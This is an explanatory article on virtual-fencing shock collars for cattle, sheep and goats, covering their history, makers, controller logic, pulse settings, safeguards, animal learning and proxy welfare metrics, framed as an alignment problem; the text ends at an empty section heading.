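# Virtual fencing and animal welfare: how to specify and monitor automated systems that steer animals

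## What is virtual fencing, and why is it a question of AI alignment?

Virtual fencing keeps grazing animals inside an area without a physical barrier. A farmer draws a boundary on a phone or computer, and each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite. As the animal nears the boundary, the collar gives a warning sound or, in some systems, a vibration. If the animal carries on, the collar gives its neck a brief electric shock. Farmers use the collars on cattle, sheep and goats, mostly to hold a herd in one place and sometimes to walk it to another, which is called virtual herding. *Independent scientific literature review on animal welfare considerations for virtual fencing* (Fisher and Cornish, 2022), written for the Australian government, treats the pairing of warning and shock as the defining feature and excludes roadside devices that scare off wildlife without a collar.

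### One cow at the boundary

A cow grazing towards the edge of her paddock wears a collar that weighs about 1.4 kg and holds a satellite receiver, a battery, a speaker, a data link and metal contacts that touch her skin. Software in the collar, called the controller, turns her position and movement into warning cues and electric pulses. The controller stores the farmer's boundary, so the fence keeps working if the phone signal drops, though the farmer then cannot see where she is.

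When an animal's position fix puts her close to the line, her collar plays a sound. The Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the British government, describes the usual sound in its *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022) as a rising scale or a tone that grows louder. King (2020), in *Enhancing the profitability and productivity of livestock farming through virtual herding technology*, describes the sequence that Australian researchers settled on. If she stops or turns away, the sound stops and she gets no pulse. If she keeps walking forward, she gets an electric pulse immediately after the sound. She may get further pulses, up to a limit. Manufacturers differ in that limit, in the strength of the pulse and in whether the controller adapts the pulse to her.

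If a dog or a low-flying aircraft frightens an animal into crossing the virtual boundary, current systems let it walk back in without an audio cue or electric pulse, and the collar then resets. A wire fence does not let it return so easily.

All of this depends on the position fix, which is imperfect. Farmers told the Animal Welfare Committee that a fenceline can drift by a couple of metres or more, so that a cow standing still inside her paddock hears the warning and may even get a shock. She did nothing to trigger it and has no obvious way to work out how to stop it.

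### From dog collars to a million cows

*Virtual fencing* (Anderson, 2007) traces the idea to Richard Peck, an American inventor who in 1973 patented a system for controlling pet dogs. Early systems marked the boundary with an antenna cable, buried or laid on the ground, and a receiver on the animal's collar reacted to the signal. Owners had to move the cable to move the fence, and an animal that escaped got the same warning and shock on its way back.

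Virtual fencing was first tried on livestock in 1987, when American researchers put Peck's dog equipment on goats to keep them on leafy spurge, a weed. They ran two trials with six collared goats in each, and shaved the goats' necks so that the electrodes touched skin. The collar beeped, then gave a mild shock two seconds later. Most goats received five or six shocks in the first five minutes of a half-hour training session and needed none after that. One goat stood motionless while the collar shocked it. The researchers called it "un-trainable" and removed it from the study.

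Other groups tried ear tags instead of collars during the 1990s, including one test on 90 steers in Texas. The tag's warning tone sounded like insects, so the steers also moved away when they heard real ones. Some animals endured the shock to follow a herdmate whose tag had failed. GPS later removed the need for transmitters on the ground. In May 2000 the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, which cut the typical error from about 100 metres to about 20. On 2 April 2001 a team at the Jornada Experimental Range in New Mexico made the first recorded use of GPS and automatic cues to control a free-ranging cow. In 2007, Anderson knew of no commercial system for livestock, and he advised against virtual fencing where the safety of people or animals required absolute control, since no animal's behaviour is fully predictable.

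CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had taken up the problem by then, with the vast cattle stations of the north in mind. Its researchers built and patented an algorithm based on how cattle learn, and by 2010 they had shown that sound and pulse together could control a herd. In 2015 a start-up, Agersens, licensed the work and began developing it into a solar-powered neckband called eShepherd, which Gallagher, a New Zealand fencing company, now sells.

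In Norway, Oscar Hovde Berntsen began working on virtual fencing in the 1990s and founded the company Nofence in 2011. Nofence ran a pilot with 850 goats in 2016, and Norway's food safety authority approved the system for goats in 2017 and for cattle and sheep in 2020. Much of Norway is too steep to fence affordably, according to Modern Farmer's *Some Norwegian Goats Are Contained Using Invisible Fences* (2021), and a boundary in an app costs nothing to move.

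Halter, the largest of the companies, was founded in New Zealand in 2016 by Craig Piggott, a 21-year-old who had grown up on a dairy farm. Dairy cows usually walk to the milking shed twice a day, so Halter built its product to herd animals as well as contain them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company calls the AI behind its collars the "cowgorithm". Another American system, Vence, belongs to the drug company Merck's animal health business and is used mainly on open rangeland.

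Sales have grown quickly. When the Animal Welfare Committee reported in October 2022, it knew of a little over 140 users in the United Kingdom. In March 2026 Halter announced that it had sold a million collars and was serving more than 2,000 farmers and ranchers in New Zealand, Australia and the United States, with Ireland and the United Kingdom to follow. Nofence had passed 200,000 collars by early 2026, according to AgTechNavigator's *Nofence pushes back on welfare concerns as it tops 200,000 collars*, and had just opened in Sweden, its sixth market. Monil, a younger Norwegian firm, reached 100,000 in the autumn. Together the three companies account for at least 1.3 million collars. That total counts sales, so the number of animals wearing a collar on a given day must be lower, though it is hard to say by how much. It also leaves out collars from eShepherd and Vence.

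Cattle account for most virtual fencing. In November 2026 Monil announced a sheep collar for American farms, at $240 each plus $40 per animal a year, with the first shipments due in spring 2027 (Daily, 2026, *Livestock monitoring start-up Monil expands tech with Sheep Collar*). The collar is about 30% lighter than Monil's cattle collar and meant only for adult sheep (Martin, 2026, *New Sheep Collar Expands Virtual Grazing Options*). Monil tested it with research institutions in Norway and Sweden. Still, there is less evidence on sheep than on cattle. The Australian project that King managed had no automated sheep collar and used hand-operated dog-training equipment instead, and Fisher and Cornish judged the welfare safeguards for cattle to be much further along than those for any other species.

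### Who wants what from the collar

Farmers want grass eaten in the right place at the right time, with less work. *The evolution of virtual fences* (Umstatter, 2010) describes the attraction as turning manual labour into "cognitive labour". Tyler Chesshir, a West Texas rancher with 200 cows and their calves on 15,000 acres, uses Nofence collars to hold cattle on hillsides they would not normally graze. *Why the future of virtual fencing isn't really about fences* (Nason, 2026) reports a conference talk by Rob Clayton, who runs eShepherd for Gallagher, about a farmer who could graze a fifth of the property for the first time since 1973, because floods along a creek had made ordinary fences hopeless there. Those are a seller's chosen examples, but the more sober case studies in King point the same way, finding that dairy and beef farms would break even on the technology at between $250 and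 a little over $400 an animal.

Manufacturers want farmers to buy collars and go on paying for them, and they want governments to allow the product. This gives them good reason to avoid hurting animals in ways a customer would notice, but it also gives them reasons to withhold information about the collars. The Animal Welfare Committee had trouble finding out how the collars were set because some companies regarded the settings as commercially sensitive, and only one published data on its sound or pulse. Halter's March 2026 announcement described collars that use "audio cues and gentle vibrations" and did not mention the electric pulse.

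The public wants several things that can conflict. Some people want to walk on grazed land. Cotoni-Coast Dairies, a stretch of federal land in California where a family runs cattle, expects 250,000 visitors a year. It is the first site to draw on a $2.7 million partnership between Halter, the Bureau of Land Management and a public-lands foundation, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Halter, BLM partner on virtual fencing* (2026). Conservationists want cattle kept away from nesting birds and brought onto overgrown heath. Other people, represented by some welfare groups, object to putting shock collars on animals at all. The Australian charity RSPCA NSW argues in *Virtual Fencing* that the evidence points to significant welfare risks and that research on species other than cattle cannot yet support safe use.

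Going by its behaviour, the animal wants grass, water, shade, rest and the company of its herd, and does not want a shock. Much of this suits the farmer too. A collar can help both by flagging a lame cow early or getting her onto better pasture. But their interests can conflict. Some farmers told the Animal Welfare Committee of cows that broke through a boundary to reach their calves and were shocked on the way. The committee also pointed out that the gains from better grazing build up slowly, so later generations of the herd are likely to enjoy most of them, while the cow now wearing the collar receives the pulses.

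### Why this is an alignment problem

In AI research, alignment often means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend. A collar that keeps a cow in the paddock is aligned in this sense. For animals, the relevant sense is wider, and means making an optimising system serve the interests of those it affects, including the cow.

A collar that beeps near a boundary and shocks beyond it follows a simple rule, but most of the optimising happens around the collar. Engineers tune the rule against records of how herds respond, and some controllers adjust the pulse to each animal's history. Nofence has data from more than 20 million grazing days and can send new settings to every collar over the air. Farmers keep the boundaries that give them the most grass. Together, the software and the people who run it search for whatever works best by their own measure of success, so the outcome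 depends heavily on what that measure is.

Most people affected by an automated decision can push back in some way. A driver can ignore bad directions or write a bad review. A cow cannot complain, refuse the collar or change the rule, but she can turn round to make the sound stop. Nofence rests much of its welfare case on this, under the heading of "predictability and avoidability". Being able to stop the sound gives her some useful control within the limits of the rule, but only if she has understood the rule. The goat that stood still in 1987 shows the difficulty. It may have been frightened, confused, or less bothered by the shock than the others, and a controller that detects only position and movement would respond the same way in each case.

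A fair judgement of virtual fencing collars has to compare them with the fences they replace, which animals did not consent to either and which also cause harm. An animal tangled in a live electric fence, for example, can get a shock about once a second until it frees itself. Unlike a wire, the software in a collar makes choices, and its owners can change those choices overnight. That creates more ways for things to go wrong, but the software can also log every pulse it gives, which gives people more to check.

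The animal's interests affect the system only through what people choose to measure and what they forbid it to do.

An objective is the result a system works to bring about. The obvious objective for a virtual fence is containment, and Nofence advertises a containment rate of 99.7%, according to AgriNews' *Nofence launches N3 cattle collar and livestock management platform* (2026). Ranchers have good reason to care about this rate, since strays take time to find. But it measures only where the animals were, so a collar that shocked them earlier and harder might score just as well.

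A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something hard to measure. Nofence reports that more than 96% of its animals' encounters with a boundary end with sound alone. The company offers this success ratio, the share of warning cues that no pulse follows, as a sign that the animals are coping. It is a reasonable sign but an incomplete one. Suppose 100 cows set off 1,000 warnings in a day and 40 of the warnings end in a pulse. The ratio is 96% whether 40 cows get one pulse each or four cows get ten each. The ratio also rises if the herd enters the warning zone more often and turns back each additional time, though the cows are hardly better off.

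A constraint is a limit that the system must stay within even when exceeding it would serve the objective. The Animal Welfare Committee wanted manufacturers to fix a maximum strength, number and duration of shocks, which a farmer could lower but never raise. Fisher and Cornish also asked for cut-offs, along with alerts to the farmer and the quick removal of animals that fail to learn. An early example of such a limit is the ear tag in the Texas trial, which locked itself after the third shock, so a steer that was still walking could leave. A constraint will sometimes let an animal out, which makes the containment rate a little worse.

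## How does the collar decide when to shock, and how hard?

A Nofence collar updates a cow's position every 15 minutes while she is well inside the boundary, and more often once she nears the edge, according to *Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System Using Tri-Axial Accelerometers* (2026). Near the edge, the controller repeatedly takes a few measurements, compares them with a rule, and acts. Nofence's version of this loop is the best documented, and for cattle it works as follows.

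1. The satellite receiver supplies the animal's position, heading and speed.
2. About a metre from the line, the speaker starts a series of tones that rise in pitch, at 82 decibels.
3. The tones last between 5 and 20 seconds, depending on whether she changes direction. If she moves away, they stop and no pulse follows.
4. If she is still at the boundary or walking over it after the fifteenth tone, the collar gives a pulse lasting one second.
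5. If she does not slow down, stop or turn, the collar can give up to two more.
6. After the third pulse the controller records her as escaped and notifies the owner. The collar goes on reporting her position but gives no more cues.
7. If she walks back inside, the collar stays silent as she crosses and then resets.

The one-metre distance and the fifteenth tone come from a Dutch trial on dairy cows, *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake*. The satellite fix can be off by 3.5 to 10 metres, so a cow may be much more or less than one metre from the line when the tones begin.

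The products differ most in step 3, the test of whether the cow is responding. UCCE Central Sierra, a University of California farm advisory office, explains that some systems give the pulse after the animal has spent a certain time near the boundary, and others when she crosses a second line further out. A cow grazing slowly along the edge could therefore get a pulse from one make of collar and none from another. Halter's beeps start only after she has crossed the boundary. According to Halter's *System overview* (2026), the beeps slow as soon as she moves her head the right way and stop when she starts to walk back. She gets no pulse as long as she is making progress, and the time allowed varies from cow to cow.

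The eShepherd controller also checks speed, and withholds the pulse if the animal is moving faster than an upper limit or, in some trials, slower than a lower one. Fisher and Cornish think the upper limit makes sense because a shock may only make a running animal run faster. They are less sure about the lower limit, but suggest that a cow who is barely moving may not connect the shock with anything she did.

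### The published settings

In 2022, Nofence was the only maker that published its pulse settings. The Animal Welfare Committee reported them as 0.2 joules (J) over one second for cattle, and 0.1 J over half a second for sheep and goats. The cattle figure was the same in the 2026 study. Nofence launched a new cattle collar, the N3, in October 2026. Western Livestock Journal's launch notice, *Nofence launches N3 virtual fence collar* (2026), covers the battery, warranty and containment rate, but not the pulse setting.

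Other makers have since published some of their figures. Gallagher's *eShepherd User Guide* (2024) specifies 0.22 J, measured into a 500-ohm test load. In its *Addendum to the independent scientific literature review on animal welfare considerations* (2023), Halter told the Australian government that its pulse never exceeded 0.18 J, delivered in 20 microseconds. It repeated the 0.18 J figure in the February 2025 edition of its *System overview*. By January 2026 the maximum had risen to 0.45 J, 2.5 times as much.

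There seems to be no comparable public figure for Vence.

| System | Energy of one pulse | Duration | Most pulses in a row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nofence, cattle | 0.2 J | 1 second | 3 | Animal Welfare Committee; the Dutch trial |
| Nofence, sheep and goats | 0.1 J | 0.5 seconds | not stated | Animal Welfare Committee |
| Halter, to early 2025 | up to 0.18 J | 20 microseconds | not stated | Halter |
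| Halter, 2026 | from under 0.1 J up to 0.45 J | not stated | not stated | Halter |
| eShepherd, 2024 | 0.22 J into 500 ohms | not stated | not stated | Gallagher |

Halter reports that 80% to 98% of cows at pasture get pulses of less than 0.2 J, depending on the time of year. The remaining 2% to 20% can get pulses stronger than the maximum the company stated in early 2025. If those shares held across the roughly 700,000 animals wearing Halter collars in January 2026, 14,000 to 140,000 animals could get these stronger pulses.

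### Why joules do not tell how much a shock hurts

A joule is a unit of energy, which is power multiplied by time, so the same number of joules can be delivered quickly or slowly. University of Wisconsin Extension (2012) describes two fence energisers, the boxes that send pulses down an electric fence, both sold as 4.5 J at 5,000 volts. One delivers its energy in 0.0003 seconds at a current of 3 amps, while the other takes twice as long at 1.5 amps.

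The gap in average power is much wider between collars. Nofence delivers 0.2 J over one second, an average of 0.2 watts, while Halter's old maximum was 0.18 J over 20 microseconds, an average of 9,000 watts.

Fisher and Cornish report that what an animal feels probably depends mostly on current. They calculate that a Nofence pulse carries about 0.07 milliamps, but this figure is probably misleading because it assumes that the current flows steadily for the whole second. Cattle should hardly notice a steady 0.07 milliamps, since people feel 1 milliamp as a tingle, and most cows in a 1986 experiment barely reacted to 2.5 milliamps through the legs. Lines, van Driel and Cooper (2013), in *The characteristics of electronic training collars for dogs*, measured 13 models of dog collar and found that each stimulus was a rapid series of very short pulses, with the highest voltages lasting a few millionths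 of a second. If Nofence collars deliver current the same way, the peak current must be far higher than the average.

The strength of the shock also depends on the electrical resistance of the animal's skin. Lines and colleagues measured a typical resistance on dogs' necks of 640,000 ohms when the coat was dry and 10,000 when it was wet. Across a similar range of resistance, the energy a collar delivered typically varied by a factor of nearly three. These figures can't be applied directly to cattle, but the Animal Welfare Committee warned that shocks may not work fully on very hairy cattle or on sheep in full wool.

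Halter compares its pulse with that of "a typical mains-powered electric fence" with an energiser of 18 to 40 J. Grumett's *Electrical shock energizer device consolidated data* lists 123 energisers sold for cattle. They averaged 4.23 J, only three reached 18 J, and the strongest was 25 J. The list mixes small portable units with large ones and counts models rather than farms, so a big dairy farm may well own something stronger. But the rating is the energy an energiser can send down kilometres of wire, and a cow who touches the wire gets only part of it. When Gallagher tested one of its own energisers, the published voltage fell from 10,000 V with nothing connected to 4,800 V across 500 ohms and 1,600 V across 100 ohms.

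Halter makes a better comparison in the same document: its strongest pulse, 0.45 J, is less than a tenth of the 5 J that the Australian and New Zealand safety standard allows an electric fence to deliver. This is true, but 5 J is a maximum, and many fences deliver much less. Of Grumett's 123 energisers, 28 are rated at 0.45 J or less, so a cow could get a weaker shock from a small portable fence than from Halter's strongest pulse.

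Grumett's average energiser has about 23 times the energy of Halter's old maximum, but only about 1.6 times the power if its pulse lasts 0.0003 seconds, as he assumes. Power doesn't measure pain either, since nerves respond less to very short pulses. Halter's collar almost certainly delivers less energy than a well-powered mains fence, but these figures don't show whether it hurts less. The human evidence is thin. Halter reports that most of its staff have felt the pulse and that it resembles a firm slap on the wrist.

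The most direct test of shock strength, Verdon's (2026) *The behavioral response of dairy cows to different shock energies*, put Halter collars on 40 cows that had never worn one, with ten cows each at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45 J. Verdon scored their reactions without knowing the settings, from 1 (no steps) to 6 (a jump, a cry or a full spin). The cows got 285 shocks in two-hour sessions. Those on stronger settings did not react more strongly, get fewer shocks or take longer to go back to grazing. Differences between individual cows accounted for 46% of the variation in reactions.

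This is useful evidence, but it comes from ten cows per setting, and Verdon designed the study to detect a shift of 0.7 points or more on the scale. She warns that it doesn't prove the four strengths are equivalent. The cows were also inexperienced, whereas on a commercial farm the cows that receive 0.45 J are those that ignored a weaker shock.

### The adaptive pulse

Nofence gives every cow the same pulse, while Halter adjusts the pulse to each cow, aiming for the weakest one that will still turn her. According to Verdon, every Halter cow trains at 0.1 J, and the controller raises the strength afterwards only if she fails to respond to the cues or later stops responding.

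Halter has not published the algorithm. The staircase, which hearing tests use to find the faintest sound a person can detect, is a simple rule of the same general kind. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose the controller starts at 0.10 J. It adds 0.05 J each time a cow walks on through a pulse, subtracts 0.05 J after three pulses in a row that turn her back, and keeps the energy between 0.10 J and 0.45 J. Suppose also that a cow who turns back only at 0.22 J or more approaches the boundary and ignores the warning six times.

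| Approach | Pulses she gets (J) | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | Ignores three, turns at the fourth |
| 2 | 0.25 | Turns |
| 3 | 0.25 | Turns, so the strength drops to 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.25 | Ignores one, turns at the next |
| 5 | 0.25 | Turns |
| 6 | 0.25 | Turns, so the strength drops to 0.20 |

The stubborn cow gets ten pulses and 2.15 J in total. A herdmate who turns at 0.10 J gets six pulses and 0.6 J. At a fixed strength of 0.25 J, each cow would get six pulses and 1.5 J. The staircase is much easier on the sensitive cow but somewhat harder on the stubborn one, because the controller has to give her pulses that are too weak before it finds her threshold. If the collar also stopped after three pulses, as Nofence's does, she would have crossed the boundary on her first approach.

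A third cow has a calf on the other side and will not turn back, however strong the pulse. Without a cut-off, the rule gives her eight pulses, rising from 0.10 J to 0.45 J. Its only input is that she kept walking, which it treats as a sign that the pulse was too weak. It would escalate in the same way for a cow that did not understand the warning.

Poor electrical contact could also cause the rule to produce the wrong setting. If a cow's thick, dry coat weakens the pulse, the controller raises the setting, and that same setting may feel much stronger after rain.

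Halter's published accounts do not explain whether a cow's pulse setting falls when she turns at the sound alone. Those turns give the controller no new information about what strength of pulse she needs. If the setting stays the same, one that was high during a hungry winter may still be high in spring. If it falls, her next pulse may be too weak and she will need another.

Verdon's result casts doubt on the method, because if cows behave much the same at 0.1 J and 0.45 J, a stronger pulse should do little to turn them. A stronger pulse could still work for a resistant minority that her 40 inexperienced cows did not include, and Halter reports such an effect from its own records.

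### Moving a herd

Halter uses two sets of rules to walk cattle to a new place, one for dairy cows and one for beef cattle.

With dairy cows, Halter uses what it calls active shifting. Sounds turn the cow left or right, and a vibration prompts her to walk on. If she stands still while the rest of the herd moves, the vibration gets stronger, and eventually the collar gives her a pulse. Halter put the build-up at 30 seconds in February 2025, but the current edition has only "after an extended period". Halter says the system disables itself if she cannot keep moving forward, but it does not explain how the controller distinguishes a cow who cannot walk from one who will not.

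The system moves beef cattle by passive shifting, in which an animal has unlimited time to move and standing still never leads to a pulse. The collar plays directional sounds, then vibrates once the animal faces the right way. When most of the herd has crossed into the new area, the boundary closes behind the animals that have crossed, and only for them. The only reason for a steer left behind to follow is that its companions have left. A steer that crosses and then turns back meets the ordinary boundary, which includes the pulse.

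In discussing virtual fences that move up behind the herd, the Animal Welfare Committee regarded using a shock to make an animal walk forward as goading in effect, which British farm assurance schemes forbid. Halter does not use such a fence, and the committee thought that individual cues like Halter's could work. However, the pulse at the end of active shifting has the same purpose as a goad, since it makes a stationary cow move.

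### What the farmer decides and what the software decides

The farmer chooses where the animals go by drawing the boundary. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* describes how Nofence's software uses that boundary to create zones, including one without cues and one where cues begin. A farm that has used eShepherd since 2024 reports on its page *eShepherd Collars* that it can schedule several moves in advance to run automatically.

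According to the makers' public accounts, software in 2026 still does not choose the pasture. In the conference talk that Nason reported, Clayton also described a Queensland farmer who was away when 300 mm of rain fell on her property. Clayton said collars would have let her find the cattle on her phone and move them from her hotel room to a place she picked. The company is also considering cameras worn by cattle that could warn of an empty water trough, but a person would still have to decide what to do about it.

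The software controls when the collar shocks. The Animal Welfare Committee knew of no livestock system that let a person shock an animal on purpose, except by moving the fence line onto it. In one system the farmer could turn the strength down. Some of the software's rules are fixed, such as the warning before every pulse and Nofence's limit of three pulses. Others, like the adaptive pulse, are based on data. Halter's engineers use records from hundreds of millions of cow-days to set how long cows get to respond, and they can update collars in the field, usually within 24 hours. Halter does not disclose how much of this is machine learning and how much is hand-written rules.

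### Safeguards

A lockout temporarily stops the collar from giving cues or pulses. It is the main protection for a confused or trapped animal, since more shocks are unlikely to help and may cause panic. Manufacturers have built in several kinds of limit.

- Nofence's cattle collar stops after three pulses. In two older trials on sheep, the collar stopped after five and stayed off until the next day.
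- Halter limits the number of shocks in a period and in a day. When a cow reaches a limit, the system switches off for a set time and can alert the farmer. It comes back on only after she has shown that she can respond to the cues.
- Halter's and eShepherd's controllers are meant to withhold pulses from an animal that is running.
- An eShepherd neckband stops enforcing the boundary when communications have been down for more than 24 hours. Halter's plan for a network failure is to hold animals where they are for a set period, so that the farmer has time to take over.
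- The collar itself gives way if it snags, at a load of about 150 kg for eShepherd and about 370 kg for Halter.

These limits can be high. The Animal Welfare Committee heard of one system that allowed up to 20 shocks in ten minutes during training. Halter's limits and pulse settings also change with the season. Cows are shocked more often when farmers restrict their feed or graze them on winter crops, because hungrier cows push harder against the boundary.

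The older version of Halter's *Animal Welfare Charter* sets out the principles behind its controller in 14 standards, some specific enough for an engineer to test. For example, the system should warn a farmer who draws a corner tighter than 45 degrees. It should also switch off cues for the whole herd if part of the herd stops responding, perhaps because a fallen tree has blocked the track.

Halter's current charter adds commitments to log severe incidents, to be able to reverse a software update that harms animals, and to keep aversive cues away from animals fleeing predators. It no longer includes the 45-degree warning or the whole-herd shut-off, though Halter may well still use both. It is also looser about what may determine the cues. The older version allowed only the animal's behaviour and location, while the current one adds the destination the farmer has set and leaves room for other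 factors.

The charter also asks for the "minimum number and minimum strength" of aversive cues needed to contain and herd each animal, but these two goals can conflict. In the staircase example, searching for the weakest pulse gave the stubborn cow ten shocks, while a fixed setting would have given her six. Halter told the Australian government that its system finds the best balance between strength and frequency for each cow, but it has not published how many weak pulses it treats as equal to one strong one.

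### What the makers keep private

Fisher and Cornish tabulated six trials of eShepherd or its prototype from 2018 to 2021. All six reported that the collar had a speed limit and a maximum number of consecutive shocks, but none gave the values, in five cases because of commercial confidentiality. Fisher and Cornish could not work out from the evidence what the limits should be, and left regulators to decide whether to set them.

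Grumett lists three makers of virtual fences, but the entries for two of them consist of question marks. Makers of fence energisers are not much more open and tend to leave out the pulse duration and current. Halter now publishes more than it did, including its maximum energy, but not its daily shock limits, how long its lockouts last or how much it raises the electric pulse a cow receives at each step.

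Researchers therefore depend on the manufacturers for basic facts about the equipment. In Verdon's trial, Halter programmed the four shock strengths and supplied the log of cues and shocks. Halter also told her that external bench tests had found the delivered energy to be within 10% of the setting. She did not measure the collars' output on the cows.

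## How do animals learn to avoid the shock?

On her first day in a collar, a cow does not know what the sound means. She can avoid the electric pulse only once she has learned that a shock follows the sound and that turning back prevents it. An animal can learn to fear the sound without learning how to prevent the shock.

### How the sound gets its meaning

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. *Developing an Ethically Acceptable Virtual Fencing System for Sheep* calls the electric pulse the unconditioned stimulus, which an animal dislikes without training. The sound is the conditioned stimulus, which matters to the animal only because the pulse has followed it. In *The Effect of Virtual Fencing Stimuli on Stress Responses and Behavior*, untrained sheep found the sound largely harmless and the pulse no worse than a common method of restraint.

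Once the sound worries an animal, she can learn to turn away from it. If she does, the sound stops and no shock comes, so she is more likely to turn away next time. This is called avoidance learning. Many papers on virtual fencing call the same process positive punishment, because walking on brings a shock and she then walks on less often. "Positive" means only that the trainer adds something, in this case a shock.

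The first few pulses teach a cow little about which way to go. Colusso, Clark and Lomax (2020), in *Should Dairy Cattle Be Trained to a Virtual Fence System as Individuals*, filmed 23 dairy cows with feed in view beyond the boundary. They counted 38 flinches, 17 turns away and 16 cases of a cow trotting or running further into the forbidden area when pulses came. In the first ten-minute test, almost every cow that met the boundary went on to the feed. None came back by herself in the first two tests, but all did in the third and fourth.

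Lee and Campbell (2021), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Approach to Assess the Welfare Impacts*, divide learning into three stages. For the first few minutes, the animal cannot avoid the pulse. Over the next few hours or days, it learns to link the sound with the pulse, and may remain anxious while it does. After that, it can predict and control what the collar does, and Lee and Campbell argue that its stress should then be no higher than normal. They put the average for cattle at 2.5 encounters with the boundary before the sound alone is enough. *A Framework to Assess the Impact of New Animal Management Technologies* gives an earlier, higher figure of about six encounters for half the cattle to learn. *Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing* found that dairy heifers learned faster if they had already experienced electric shocks.

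An animal could also learn to keep away from the place where she got a shock. That works well with a wire, which she can see and which mostly stays put. With a virtual fence, she may refuse good grass after the farmer moves the line. In *Controlling Within-Field Sheep Movement Using Virtual Fencing*, researchers kept sheep out of the top of a paddock for three days and then removed the boundary. The sheep crossed the old line within 30 minutes, so they had learned to associate the shock with the sound rather than the place.

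### Why the sound has to be reliable

A trained cow depends on a rule that a pulse follows the sound if she walks on, but not if she turns back. The system can fail to follow either part of this rule.

If an animal walks on after the sound and feels no pulse, the sound starts to lose its meaning as a warning, which psychologists call extinction. A loose collar or a thick coat can keep the pulse from reaching the animal. Lee and Campbell describe cattle that got poor or inconsistent pulses, tossed their heads and kept walking. Other animals may follow them and so receive more cues and pulses.

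A lockout can have a similar effect, because a cow that keeps walking until the pulses stop ends up on fresh grass with a silent collar. University of Arizona Cooperative Extension warns that livestock may learn that the cues stop once they have crossed the boundary. The lockout is still worth having, though it gives some animals a reason to keep going.

The opposite failure is a pulse delivered even though the animal responded. The eShepherd prototypes had a special rule for grazing, because a cow that grazes across the line stops repeatedly anyway, and the controller cannot distinguish this from a response to the sound. *Virtual Fence Responses Are Socially Facilitated in Beef Cattle* (Keshavarzi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that a grazing cow received a pulse if she heard three sounds in a row without turning round. A cow that had learned that stopping was enough would have had no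 reason to expect this pulse. Lomax, Colusso and Clark (2019) could not count these pulses in *Does Virtual Fencing Work for Grazing Dairy Cattle?* because the collar's log did not distinguish them from other pulses.

Nofence deliberately changes the rule for ending the warning sound during training. In *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*, Perea, Macon and colleagues (2026) explain that a new collar starts in a teaching mode, in which the sound stops as soon as the animal halts or turns slightly. After 20 successes, the collar switches to its standard mode, and the sound stops only when the animal has moved back about two metres. The easy start helps the animal find the right response, but after the switch, halting no longer ends the sound.

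### Prediction and control

A shock is predictable if the animal can tell that it is coming, and controllable if she can prevent it by what she does. Experiments on rats in the 1970s showed that both matter. Rats that could prevent a shock by turning a wheel were no more stressed than rats that got none. Rats that could not prevent the shock but had a warning light did about as well, perhaps because they knew they were safe while the light was off.

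Kearton, Marini and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses*, tested the idea on 80 Merino ewes in Australia. The experimenters operated dog-training collars by hand to control exactly when each ewe heard the sound or got a pulse. For two weeks the ewes wore dummy collars and got used to handling. Sixty of them then had one training session of about three minutes on each of four days, in a lane with other sheep penned at the far end to attract them.

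Twenty ewes could avoid the pulse. They heard a two-second sound as they neared an invisible line, and a pulse followed only if they kept going. They averaged 3.6 pulses in the first session and 2.4 in the second. Another 40 ewes heard the sound five times a session and got a pulse every time, whatever they did. The remaining 20 had no training.

Two days later, each ewe spent a minute alone in the lane. The researchers filmed her and logged her body temperature. They also took blood before the test and four times in the following hour to measure the stress hormone cortisol.

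| Training | On the test day | Time running in the first 10 seconds | Ewes that leapt, reared, fell or hunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No sound, no pulse | 0.7 seconds | 1 of 19 |
| Pulse avoidable | Sound only | 1.1 seconds | 3 of 19 |
| Pulse unavoidable | Sound only | 1.8 seconds | 2 of 20 |
| Pulse unavoidable | Sound and pulse | 5.7 seconds | 11 of 20 |

Ewes that had learned to avoid the pulse behaved much like untrained ewes, and the two groups did not differ significantly in cortisol or temperature. Ewes that got an unavoidable pulse ran for more than half of the first ten seconds. Ten minutes after the test, their cortisol and temperature were higher than in the untrained ewes, but not significantly higher than in the ewes that could avoid the pulse. There were no significant differences at later times.

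The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the sound alone does not much distress a sheep that knows how to respond to it. It does not isolate the effect of control, because the ewes that reacted most were also the only ones shocked on the test day, and the shock itself could explain their reaction. It is fairer to compare the two groups that heard only the sound, one of which had learned to avoid the shock while the other never could. These groups did not differ significantly. Kearton and colleagues also point out that running by itself raises cortisol and temperature.

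The researchers did not test a shock without warning, because a ewe shocked in the lane would soon treat the lane itself as the warning. They also replaced one ewe that failed to learn. The results from the calm group therefore show how the system affects animals that have learned how it works.

### Two ways to score learning

To tell whether an animal has learned, most studies count her warnings and pulses and work out her success ratio:

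success ratio = (warning cues − electric pulses) ÷ warning cues

The confidence ratio also takes account of how often she has responded correctly. A success is a warning without a pulse, and the count stops at 20:

confidence ratio = success ratio × (successes, up to 20) ÷ 20

A cow with ten warnings and one pulse has nine successes and a success ratio of 0.9, so her confidence ratio is 0.9 × 9 ÷ 20, or about 0.41. A cow with 40 warnings and four pulses has the same success ratio but a confidence ratio of 0.9. A cow with one warning and no pulse has a success ratio of 1 but a confidence ratio of 0.05. A cow that never goes near the boundary has no success ratio.

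The confidence ratio is meant to separate animals that know the rule from animals that stay well away from the line, but it depends heavily on how often they meet the boundary. In the dairy trial in *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake*, some cows moved to a new plot every week and others every day. By the fourth week, their success ratios were close, at 0.93 for weekly moves and 0.98 for daily moves, but their confidence ratios were 0.28 and 0.59. The cows moved daily heard 14 warnings a day, compared with six for the others, so they had more chances to score and were probably not twice as confident.

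Both ratios can mislead once people treat them as targets, a problem that belongs with the question of what the system should optimise.

### What happened in the training trials

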